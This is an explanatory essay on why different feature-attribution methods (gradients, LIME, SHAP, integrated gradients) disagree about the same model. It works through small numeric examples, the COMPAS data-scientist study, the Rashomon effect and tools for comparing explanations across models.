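# When Explanations of the Same AI Model Disagree: Help or Harm to the People Who Act on Them

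## What an explanation of a model is, and how two of them can disagree

Banks use machine-learning models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to flag patients who may be ill. Some of these models, such as a weighted sum of five quantities, are simple enough to understand directly, but the most accurate ones often have too many interacting parts. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore developed explanation methods, procedures that take a model and an input and return an account of why the model gave its output. Most of these methods analyze a trained model without changing it.

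Explanations come in several forms, two of which are especially common. One is feature attribution, which gives each input feature (each separate quantity that goes into the model) a signed number for its share in the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache get positive weights, and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one. A doctor can compare this list with what she knows about flu before acting on the prediction.

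A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the model's output, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 5,000 more a year. The applicant can act on that, whereas an attribution would show her only how much each feature weighed in the decision, which the counterfactual leaves out. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) describes a design workshop for a diagnostic tool in which many doctors said they would prefer alternative hypotheses, such as counterfactual examples, to the attributions the tool gave them.

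An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does. Two attributions of the same prediction can differ and still both be faithful. A two-feature model, presented after the methods, is enough to show this.

### Four ways to compute an attribution

The plain gradient is the oldest method and takes the least computation. It is the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature at the given input, or how fast the output would change if that feature increased slightly and the others stayed the same.

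LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, treats the model as a black box. It makes many variations of the input by randomly switching off parts of it, and runs the model on each one. It then fits a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to variations closer to the original input. The formula's coefficients are the attribution.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts with every feature absent, adds the features one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the output. These changes can depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages them over all possible orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, treats an absent feature as unknown, so the starting point is the model's average output. For a linear model with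 independent features, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times its value minus its average, with the subtraction done first.

Integrated gradients came from a defect of the plain gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a one-feature model whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the slope is zero. The gradient therefore assigns the feature no importance, although it is the only feature there is. Their remedy starts from a baseline, a reference input against which the method measures each feature's contribution. The method follows the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the slopes along the way:

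IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The contributions then sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. The 2017 paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its class with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers four new sets of conditions under which the method is unique within a defined class.

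### One prediction, three correct attributions

Suppose a model computes f = 3a + b. For the input a = 1, b = 5, the output is 8. The formula fully describes the model. Which feature matters more, a or b?

The gradient is (3, 1), because one more unit of a adds 3 to the output and one more unit of b adds 1. By this measure, a ranks above b.

The baseline can instead be (0, 0), where the output is 0. Moving a from 0 to 1 adds 3, and moving b from 0 to 5 adds 5. The attribution is (3, 5), which accounts for the full 8 and gives b the larger share.

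The final baseline is (0, 6), where the output is 6, so the difference to explain is only 2. Moving a from 0 to 1 still adds 3, but b now falls from 6 to 5, which subtracts 1. The attribution is (3, −1), and the sign of b's attribution has flipped.

| Question | Share of a | Share of b | What the shares add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does the output move if a feature rises? | 3 | 1 | nothing in particular |
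| What lifted the output from its level at (0, 0)? | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Why does the output differ from its level at (0, 6)? | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The rows in the table are all correct answers to different questions about one model and one input. But suppose f is a credit score and (0, 6) is the average applicant. A lender who compares this applicant against the average will tell her that b counted against her, while a lender who compares her against zero will tell her that b helped her most.

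In this case, the name of the method hardly matters. Because the model is linear, integrated gradients and SHAP give identical answers when they use the same reference point. If the features are independent and average 0 and 6, the one-line SHAP formula also gives (3, −1). A LIME-style linear regression could produce more than one of the rows. It gives the slopes (3, 1) if fitted to the values of a and b themselves, and (3, 5) if fitted, with no penalty for complexity, to on/off switches that replace a feature by zero.

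The gradient also depends on the units of the inputs. If we measure b in tens, 5 becomes 0.5 and the same model becomes f = 3a + 10b. The gradient is now (3, 10), which ranks b first, while the attribution against zero is still (3, 5). The change of units has reversed the gradient's ranking without changing anything about any applicant.

### Disagreement without a broken method

Real models are not linear, which leaves open how much of the disagreement between methods on a real network comes from the methods measuring different things. Koenen and Wright (2024) tested this in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* with artificial data generated from a known formula, so they knew each feature's true effect. In one setup, the outcome was X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, with X₂ averaging 2, and the network learned from 2,000 examples. In that network,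 X₂ contributes about 2 on average when measured against zero, but about 0 when measured against its own mean.

They then ran larger simulations with twelve features, repeated 200 times, and checked how closely each method's attributions tracked the true effects across 1,000 test cases. Methods that measure against the feature averages, and those built on Shapley values, tracked the true effects closely. So did most of the other methods once the researchers centred the data on zero. Plain gradients did badly because they measure sensitivity, which is 3 both for an applicant with a = 0 and for one with a = 10, even though the contributions of a are very different. But gradients were close to perfect at separating ten features that mattered from ten that did not when the effects were linear, and they did better on this task than several methods that had beaten them before. Koenen and Wright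 conclude that different baselines are the main cause of the disagreement.

The conclusion rests on simple simulated data, with no correlated features and no interactions between features, and on networks of one plain, fully connected type. The methods were also scored by correlation, which ignores any constant shift. In the worked example, the attribution of b is b against one baseline and b − 6 against the other, so the two correlate perfectly over any group of applicants. A researcher looking at the whole group would see agreement, even though an applicant with b = 5 gets a positive attribution from one baseline and a negative one from the other. The finding therefore rebuts the charge that the methods are defective, but it does little to help someone who has to read a single explanation.

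The baseline is one of several settings that a user may never see. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field and sorts these hidden choices into five kinds. Two are the baseline, or reference point, and the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent. Some methods depend on the path from the reference point to the input, and others on which altered inputs count as nearby. Methods that pass credit backwards through a network's layers depend on the rule for what the layers must conserve.

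The value function is the least intuitive of these, and a variation on the example shows its effect. Suppose a model computes 8a and ignores b, and we apply it to people whose b is always exactly five times their a, with both averaging zero. For a person with a = 1 and b = 5, the output is again 8. If "absent" means that we replace the feature with its average and leave the other alone, SHAP gives (8, 0). If "absent" means that we don't know the feature but may infer it from the other, then knowing b is as good as knowing a, and SHAP gives (4, 4), assigning half the credit to a feature the model never uses. Sarpong and Commey report that some researchers fault the second definition for confusing association with cause, while others object that the first tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as a = 1 with b = 0.

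Two methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, describe a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, the first number is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, (1, 0). The Shapley calculation changes the numbers from their baseline values to their input values one at a time. The first change has no effect because the other number is still zero, and the second raises the output to 1. Averaging over both orders gives each number half the credit, (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

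Sarpong and Commey conclude from cases like these that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their settings; where the settings differ, the disagreement reflects the settings. They suggest checking first whether both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then whether they use the same baseline and the same notion of absence, and finally how large the approximation error is in each. Researchers should report that the methods disagree in substance only when none of these accounts for the difference.

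This is good advice, but the principle goes slightly too far. If a model only adds up separate effects of its features, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a common baseline must give the same result, because each feature's share is the change in its own term. When the two differ, as they do for the model that returns the smaller of two numbers, the difference proves that the features interact. A developer can therefore learn something true about the model from the disagreement, even though the methods took different paths.

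The principle does not justify every method, however. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment on guided backpropagation, a technique that highlights parts of an image. When the experimenters replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, the highlighted pictures stayed visually similar. Replacing the weights destroyed the trained model, so the pictures could not have been describing it. Some explanations that disagree are therefore wrong, but the disagreement alone does not show which.

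### Methods, runs and models

The disagreements so far have been method disagreements, in which different explanation methods, or different settings of one method, produce different explanations of the same prediction by the same model.

Run-to-run disagreement arises when one method explains the same prediction differently each time it is run, usually because it relies on random sampling. Computing a gradient twice on a fixed model gives the same result, but LIME draws a new set of variations each time, and the common black-box version of SHAP also works from a sample. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise because it gives distant samples little weight. Three years later, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that users should not overlook. More samples reduce this kind of disagreement, but they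 cannot reconcile (3, 5) with (3, −1).

In model disagreement, different models give different predictions, or give the same prediction for different reasons. The numbers above include an example of the second kind. Among people whose b is always five times their a, the models 3a + b and 8a always produce the same output, so no test on those people can tell them apart. But measured against (0, 0), the first model relies on b more than on a, with an attribution of (3, 5), while the second relies only on a, with an attribution of (8, 0). Each attribution is faithful to its own model.

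Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set is the set of models for a task whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, write it in terms of loss, a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are:

R(F, f⋆, ε) = { f ∈ F such that L(f) ≤ L(f⋆) + ε }

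Here F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the loss of model f, f⋆ is a best model, and ε is the margin. When ε is zero, the set contains only the models tied for best. As ε grows, the set includes more models and usually more ways of reaching the same predictions. Nobody can list the whole set for a realistic task, so researchers sample from it. Poiret and colleagues compared SHAP explanations of well-performing models on five public datasets. The explanations varied widely when the models had learned from fewer than 128 examples and became more similar as the data grew. More ordinary data would not help with the pair above, because only people whose b is not five times their a could separate those two models.

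Bove and colleagues instead sort contradictions by where the reader encounters them. Explanations are "competing" when parts of one explanation, or members of one set, conflict. For example, a lender might give an applicant two counterfactual explanations, one advising a larger loan and the other a smaller one. Explanations are "unstable" when one method gives inconsistent results for inputs that are identical or seem alike. They are "incompatible" when the conflicting explanations come from different methods, or from one method with different parameters.

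Incompatible explanations are the same thing as method disagreement, and the disagreement between the two baselines in the worked example is a case of it. Unstable explanations overlap with run-to-run disagreement only where the inputs are identical. If two applicants look alike to a loan officer but the model's output changes sharply between them, a faithful explanation ought to differ too. The typology has no class for disagreement between models, since it assumes a single accurate model. Competing explanations can arise even with one model, one method and one run. Bove and colleagues describe the reader's reaction as "Why is it different?", and a reader who sees a contradiction on the screen cannot tell which of these situations she is in.

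### Trust and reliance

How the contradiction affects her is a separate question, and answering it takes more than one measurement. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once in use. Both kinds of trust combine a state of mind with a course of action. It is clearer to use "trust" only for the confidence people say they have in a model, and to examine their decisions separately. Those decisions can show overreliance, which is following a model's output when it is wrong, or underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right.

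Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who follows every answer makes 20 mistakes, all from overreliance. Suppose conflicting explanations then make her warier, so that she rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers but also 20 of the 80 right ones. Her overreliance has halved, and researchers who measured only overreliance would call this a success. But she now makes 30 mistakes instead of 20, 10 from following wrong answers and 20 from rejecting right ones. A questionnaire would probably show that her trust had dropped, but it would show the same drop if she had rejected only the 10 wrong answers and made 10 mistakes in total.

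Explanations can change how much people say they trust a model, whether or not the model deserves it. Bove and colleagues cite studies in which people trusted a system more simply because it came with an explanation, whatever the quality of that explanation. But they also say that people give bad news more weight than good news of the same strength, so seeing a system's weaknesses early can greatly reduce trust. Contradictory explanations are a visible weakness, so a fall in trust is easy to predict. It is much harder to guess whether people then become better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

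Whether disagreement between explanations helps or harms people depends partly on why they want an explanation. A developer wants to know what is wrong with the model and can keep investigating until she finds out. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject, and this explanation alone was enough to reject the model. If a second method had given a different list of words, the developer could have changed the baseline, rerun both methods, retrained the model without the message headers and checked again.

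A doctor has to accept or reject a single prediction about her patient, and a loan applicant has to understand or contest a single refusal. Neither chose the baseline, and usually neither knows there was one. The developer can investigate a disagreement between explanations, but the doctor and the applicant need an explanation they can act on today, and it is an open question whether a second, conflicting one helps them get it.

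## Data scientists comparing explanations of one recidivism model

Data scientists have the means to investigate a disagreement between explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how they respond to one. They interviewed 25 data scientists, measured how much six explanation methods disagree on real data, and ran an online study in which people chose between conflicting explanations of the same neural network.

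### What data scientists count as disagreement

The 25 interviewees worked for American technology and finance companies, and all of them already used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their jobs. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into some form of disagreement. Because the interviewees were regular users of such tools, data scientists in general may meet the problem less often.

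All but one of the interviewees thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, so they compared other things. For 21, two explanations disagreed if they had different top features, usually the first five to ten. Nineteen looked at the signs of those features and 18 at their order. Sixteen also checked the relative order of particular features they cared about, such as whether salary outweighed credit score.

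One interviewee had seen two explanations of the same loan denial. In the first, a past bankruptcy counted towards denial, and in the second it counted against denial. The interviewee would trust the prediction given the first explanation but not the second, even though the model and the prediction were the same. If the second explanation was faithful, the model had learned something strange about bankruptcy, and preferring the first would hide that.

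### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' criteria into six measures. Four of them use only the top k features of each explanation, those with the largest numbers regardless of sign. Suppose k is 3 and two methods explain the same loan refusal. The first method's top three features are, in order, debt (−), income (+), and age (−). The second method's are debt (−), age (+), and job tenure (−).

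Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that the two lists have in common:

feature agreement = |top_k(A) ∩ top_k(B)| / k

Both lists contain debt and age, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only shared features that have the same position in both lists. Only debt does, so rank agreement is 1/3. Sign agreement counts only shared features that have the same sign in both lists. Again only debt does, so sign agreement is also 1/3. Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign. Only debt has both, so signed rank agreement is 1/3 as well.

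The other two measures compare the order of any set of features the user selects, and they ignore signs. Suppose the four features above are the only ones, so that job tenure comes fourth in the first explanation and income comes fourth in the second. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. There are six pairs, and the explanations differ on two of them (income against age, and income against job tenure), so the score is 4/6. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks,

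rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Income moves by two places, and age and job tenure by one each, so the squared rank differences sum to 6 and the rank correlation is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

A low score is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated explanations would score. The last column of the table gives that baseline for seven features and k = 5, as in the main experiment, assuming random order and signs.

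| Measure | What has to match | Loan example | Average for two random explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Membership of the top k | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | Membership and position | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | Membership and sign | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | Membership, position and sign | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Order within each pair | 0.67 | 0.50 |
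| Rank correlation | Order of the whole set | 0.40 | 0 |

Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial when the rank correlation is below 0.5 or any of the other scores is below 0.75. The 0.75 threshold is very demanding for signed rank agreement, but barely better than chance for feature agreement in this setting, because any two lists of five out of seven features must share at least three. The measures also give no credit for a near miss. A softer version of rank agreement, tested in the paper's appendix, gives partial credit to features that move only a little, raising the loan example from 0.33 to 0.56. They report that disagreement on the real data was also slightly milder under similar measures.

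None of the six measures can distinguish an error from a difference in what the methods measure. The attributions (3, 5) and (3, −1) from the earlier two-feature model are both correct, but they rank the two features in opposite order, so their rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible. The scores can also hide differences between models, which matters more to a developer choosing among several.

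### How far six methods disagree on real data

The experiment covered LIME, KernelSHAP (the common black-box version of SHAP), the plain gradient, integrated gradients, Gradient×Input and SmoothGrad. Gradient×Input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many points around the input. For methods that rely on sampling, the researchers raised the number of samples until adding more barely changed the explanations, or set it far above the usual recommendation. The disagreement in the results therefore comes mostly from differences between methods, with little from variation between runs of the same method.

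The main dataset came from COMPAS, a commercial program that judges in the United States use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The dataset describes each defendant by seven features: age, sex, race, number of prior crimes, degree of the charge, length of stay in jail, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. Krishna and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether COMPAS had rated the defendant as high or low risk. The network was right about 73 per cent of the time on new cases, slightly less often than the three simpler models they trained on the same data.

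For 14 of the 15 possible pairs of the six methods, the rank correlation was negative for at least several defendants, meaning the two methods ranked the features in closer to opposite orders than the same order. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did Gradient×Input and integrated gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed with those in the other. We should expect this, because the first two methods measure sensitivity and the other two measure contributions. For a linear model, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same numbers as Gradient×Input.

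The methods sometimes disagreed more on German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants with 20 features. The researchers suggest that more features leave more room for different rankings, but their follow-up only weakly supports this. They saw no drastic change when they added datasets with up to 128 features, although LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest one. Model complexity may also matter, because disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural networks compared with logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum.

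The text experiment used a network that sorts news articles into four categories, with each word as a feature. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of explanation methods, which they describe as disagreement on over 90 per cent of the top features. But rank agreement counts a word as a disagreement even if one method ranks it third and the other fourth, so the methods had more in common than this figure suggests. The plain gradient and Gradient×Input shared 61 per cent of their top words. LIME had an average rank correlation of 0.273 with the other methods, and KernelSHAP 0.113.

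For images, how closely the methods agreed depended on what the researchers treated as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, which worked with whole patches of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95 per cent of their top patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that worked with single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. However, two methods can highlight the same dog and still rank its thousands of pixels in unrelated orders, so a person looking at the two pictures might not see a conflict.

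### Choosing between two explanations

The online study asked people to make the choice themselves. Krishna and colleagues report 24 participants in one place and 25 in another, but their breakdown of 13 academics (graduate students and postdoctoral researchers) and 12 people from industry adds up to 25. Five of the 25 had never used explanation methods in their work, and 12 had already taken part in the interviews.

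Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions, with a bar for each of the seven features. The instructions told them to assume that the network had correctly predicted a high risk. They first rated how far the two explanations in each pair agreed. They rated the explanations as mostly or completely disagreeing in 68 per cent of answers, mostly agreeing in 28 per cent, and completely agreeing in 4 per cent. It is hard to know how typical these pairs were, because the main text describes them as selected for high disagreement, whereas an appendix describes them as the cases with the highest rank correlation, which would have selected for agreement.

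Participants who saw any disagreement then chose which explanation to rely on or answered "it depends". More than a quarter of these responses therefore came from people who thought the explanations mostly agreed. Participants answered "it depends" in 38 per cent of cases, which leaves an average of about 31 per cent for each of the two methods on the screen. They chose KernelSHAP far more often than that, at 66.7 per cent, and Gradient×Input far less often, at 7.0 per cent.

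The reasons participants gave had more to do with the methods than with the explanations themselves. The most common reason, at 33 per cent, was that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper behind it. Habit with this kind of data, as in "I use LIME for structured data", made up another 23 per cent. This helps explain why integrated gradients was among the four most popular methods and Gradient×Input came last, although the two had agreed strongly in the researchers' own measurements on this network. Participants favoured integrated gradients mostly because they thought its paper was better. Everyone who compared the plain gradient with SmoothGrad saw at least some agreement between them, but everyone who picked one picked SmoothGrad.

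In 32 per cent of cases, participants favoured one explanation because it fitted their intuition better. Intuition can be a useful check on a model, but it is a poor way to choose between explanations, because an explanation should reveal what the model does even when that is unreasonable. One participant observed that Gradient×Input showed only age and race as having an effect, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. If the network did rely on race, that explanation would be the one to keep. Another preferred the plain gradient because it gave positive weight to features that seemed relevant for predicting recidivism, including whether the defendant had reoffended. But the network's task was to reproduce the COMPAS rating, which judges use before anyone knows whether the defendant will reoffend, so a feature's relevance to recidivism is no evidence that the network used it.

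When KernelSHAP disagreed with another method, participants from industry chose it 80 per cent of the time and academics 60 per cent. Participants from industry also appealed to theory more often than academics did (42 per cent against 25) and to intuition less often (26 per cent against 40). With a dozen people in each group, these gaps could easily be due to chance.

The 38 per cent of answers grouped as "it depends" ranged from confused to correct. Some participants didn't know which method to trust, and others would have asked a domain expert or combined the two explanations. One correctly answered that the choice depended on whether the user wanted a comparison with a baseline or a description of the model's behaviour near this case.

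### The 86 per cent

After comparing the five pairs, participants answered questions about their own work. Krishna and colleagues conclude from the answers that 86 per cent of respondents either used ad hoc heuristics or were uncertain how to resolve disagreements. This percentage is based on far fewer people than took part in the study. Of the 20 participants who had used explanation methods, one declined to answer and 14 said they encountered disagreements in their daily work. Three of the other five said they hadn't really paid attention to the issue.

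Of those 14 people, seven resolved disagreements by personal preference or rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two would use a metric to check which explanation was more faithful. The 86 per cent combines the first two groups, 12 people in all, who make up just under half of the 25 participants. Even if the 14 were a random sample of data scientists who meet disagreements, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 60 to 96 per cent. The sample was not random, because Krishna and colleagues recruited through explainable-AI groups and mailing lists.

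The figure also combines quite different habits as if they were equally bad. Picking a method because its software has good documentation is arbitrary, but picking one for its theoretical properties may not be, if the user knows what the theory guarantees and needs that guarantee. Krishna and colleagues called the heuristics "arbitrary" in the 2022 text and "ad hoc" in the journal version (2024).

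The two people who would use a metric had the most systematic approach, but they would soon face the same problem in choosing a metric. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares metrics meant to measure how faithful an explanation is on tabular data. There are many such metrics, and users are left unsure how to choose between them. In the journal version of their paper, Krishna and colleagues suggest defining what the explanation is for and selecting the method that best serves that purpose before turning to any metric.

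The study gives good evidence that these participants encountered disagreements and lacked a shared way to resolve them, but no evidence that their decisions suffered, because no participant had to decide anything about a defendant or about whether to deploy the network. The researchers infer that practitioners may rely on misleading explanations when they make consequential decisions. That would require the explanation a person picks to be unfaithful and to change her decision. The researchers tested neither condition, and the study could not have detected overreliance because every prediction on the screen was assumed to be correct.

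### Earlier studies of users

Some of the confusion may have had little to do with disagreement. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools and surveyed another 197. The tools were the SHAP software package and one that fits generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature so that the user can read the model directly. According to Krishna and colleagues, the data scientists did not understand the techniques well and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. If people struggle with a single tool, their confusion when they see two explanations does not show that the second one caused it. A comparison group that saw only one explanation of each prediction would have helped separate these causes, but the online study had none.

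*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson and colleagues, 2021) is about global feature attributions, which rank features by their importance to a model as a whole instead of to one prediction. Bove and colleagues cite it and the study by Krishna and colleagues as evidence that disagreement between methods confuses users. They add that this confusion lowers trust, so users either reject the whole system or choose an explanation for questionable reasons, such as the method's popularity. The COMPAS study supports the claim about questionable choices but not the one about trust, because its questionnaire had no question about how much participants trusted the network.

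### Giving analysts tools to examine the disagreement

Participants in the online study saw two bar charts and could only choose between them. Data scientists have more options, and some researchers argue that disagreement between explanations would be useful to them if they had the right tools. Visagreement, an interactive interface from 2025, lets users explore where feature attributions for individual predictions agree and disagree. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) compares attributions with a different kind of explanation, the if-then rules inside the model.

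XALIGN works with a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The software extracts the rules from the trees and computes attributions with LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses the structure of the trees. It then draws a heat map for each method. Each row is a feature, each column is a range of its values, and the colour shows whether values in that range push the prediction towards or away from a class. Squares on top of the colours show how many rules involve that range. The analyst looks for conflicts between the maps, or between the colours and the squares, and compares them with what she knows about the subject.

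Kathirgamanathan and colleagues compared explanations of a 200-tree forest trained on the German Credit data and found disagreements that an analyst using only one method would have missed. All three attribution methods linked long loans and large loan amounts to bad credit risk, and the rules generally supported them. The methods also agreed that being among the youngest applicants raised the risk, but only TreeSHAP and LIME clearly showed lower risk for several of the older groups. For applicants with other instalment plans, the three attribution methods agreed with each other, but the rules indicated the opposite effect.

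It is less clear what she should conclude. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so their difference over age may come from KernelSHAP's sampling or from a different definition of an absent feature, rather than from anything to do with age. The rules and attributions also conflict partly because they measure different things. The researchers point out that a split deep inside a tree produces rules even if very few cases reach it, while attributions reflect how much the prediction changes. A feature can therefore appear in many rules and have almost no effect. The analyst has to rule out causes like these before she investigates the model, and a side-by-side display leaves that work to her.

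Agreement between the maps needs to be interpreted with the same care. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues regard it as evidence that a pattern is not an artefact of one technique, but warn that it does not make the model correct or fair. This evidence is weaker when the methods are similar, so agreement between two versions of SHAP adds little, as does agreement between Gradient×Input and integrated gradients on the COMPAS data.

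Three experts then tried XALIGN in individual sessions, thinking aloud as they worked. Two specialized in visualization and one in meteorological data. After an introduction with the credit data, they examined a model that classified weather events by whether a weather simulation, the instruments or both had detected ice in the clouds. All three agreed that they could identify the features driving the predictions and that the display would help them avoid over-trusting a model. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The meteorological expert, who knew the subject best, had more trouble than the others relating the rules to the attributions.

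These results are encouraging for the interface but provide little evidence about disagreement. On the weather data, the three attribution methods showed the same general pattern and differed only in intensity, so the experts had few conflicts to examine. There was no other tool to compare XALIGN with, and the researchers left for future work the last step of their workflow, in which users improve the data or the model after finding a contradiction. The experts expected the display to prevent over-trust, but nobody tested this by giving them wrong predictions to catch.

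## Developers choosing between models that predict alike

The participants in the COMPAS study had one model and several explanation methods. A developer choosing a model to deploy often has one explanation method and several models with about the same accuracy. Conflicting explanations are most clearly useful in this situation. If two of the models make the same predictions for different reasons, she wants their explanations to differ, because their accuracy doesn't help her choose.

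### Explanations for questioning a model

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, argue that explainable AI has confused the needs of two groups. Patients, bank customers and other users need simple explanations while a model is in use. The people who build, test and audit models need faithful explanations, mostly during training, and can handle complicated ones. Biecek and Samek call work for users BLUE XAI and work for developers RED XAI, after the blue teams that defend a computer system and the red teams that attack it to find its weaknesses. They argue that surveys of the field concentrate on BLUE goals such as trust and neglect methods for finding faults.

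Biecek and Samek want developers to combine several explanation methods, because different methods measure different things. They count the idea of one "true" explanation among the field's fallacies. Likewise, they argue that a developer can understand a model better by contrasting it with others from its Rashomon set, such as by comparing the model now in use with a newly trained challenger. One of their illustrations plots how the predictions of several Covid-19 mortality models change with a patient's age and other illnesses. If all the models are accurate, the developer can pick the one that best fits medical knowledge, or the one that discriminates least.

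This position paper offers examples but no experiment. Biecek and Samek object to reviewers who demand a user study for every new method, since lay users never see a debugging tool. That is a fair objection to testing such tools on lay users, but developers are users too. Biecek and Samek also say that a method is good if it provides a measurable benefit, which here would be a better choice of model. The paper notes that both developers and lay users use SHAP, so an attribution that helped a developer choose a model may later reach an applicant as the reason for her refusal.

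### How often models that agree give different reasons

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a single-author preprint from March, measured how often models that agree on a prediction differ in their explanations. The study used 24 datasets and five models. Four (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forest) combine many decision trees, and the fifth was logistic regression. The analysis kept only the test cases on which all five models gave the same answer, 68.3 per cent of cases on average. It then compared the SHAP attributions of every pair of models on each case, which gave 93,510 comparisons.

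In 35.4 per cent of comparisons, the rank correlation between the two attributions was below 0.5. Across 20 of the datasets, 76.8 per cent of pairs differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8.0 per cent shared none of the three. The 76.8 per cent includes every pair in which only the third and fourth features changed places. Two random rankings of 20 features, the number in the study's median dataset, would differ on at least one of the top three 99.9 per cent of the time and share none of them about 60 per cent of the time. The attributions therefore agreed far more than chance would predict.

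Even a partial difference in explanations can change the outcome of an audit. In a separate case study, Thackshanaramana used Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, and selected 200 people for whom XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction. XGBoost's top features were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor who checks whether sex is among the top three features would flag the logistic regression and pass XGBoost.

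The developer should not conclude that XGBoost is the fairer model, because a model can learn a person's sex from the relationship feature, which has values such as "husband" and "wife", without giving any weight to the "sex" feature. The two models may be using different features to treat men and women differently, so she should compare their predictions for men and women directly. An auditor who saw only the XGBoost explanation would not have been alerted to make this comparison, and a company could choose XGBoost just to pass the audit.

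The attributions can differ when the real data contain an interaction between features, which a tree-based model can learn and a linear model cannot. A tree-based model can learn, for instance, that education raises predicted income more for people with long experience. In a linear model, a feature's attribution does not depend on the values of the other features, as the earlier SHAP formula shows. Thackshanaramana argues from this that the gap between the two model families persists however much data they learn from, and that model family drives the disagreement.

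A further experiment, which added neural networks, only partly supports this:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear with linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree-based with tree-based | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural with neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear with tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear with neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural with tree-based | 0.509 | 48.8% |

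Explanations of two neural networks disagreed almost as often as those of a linear model and a tree-based one, which Thackshanaramana acknowledges as a limitation. Explanations of two linear models can also disagree, as with the earlier models 3a + b and 8a, which give the same outputs but weight the features differently. Correlated features are enough to cause this disagreement, even when the features don't interact.

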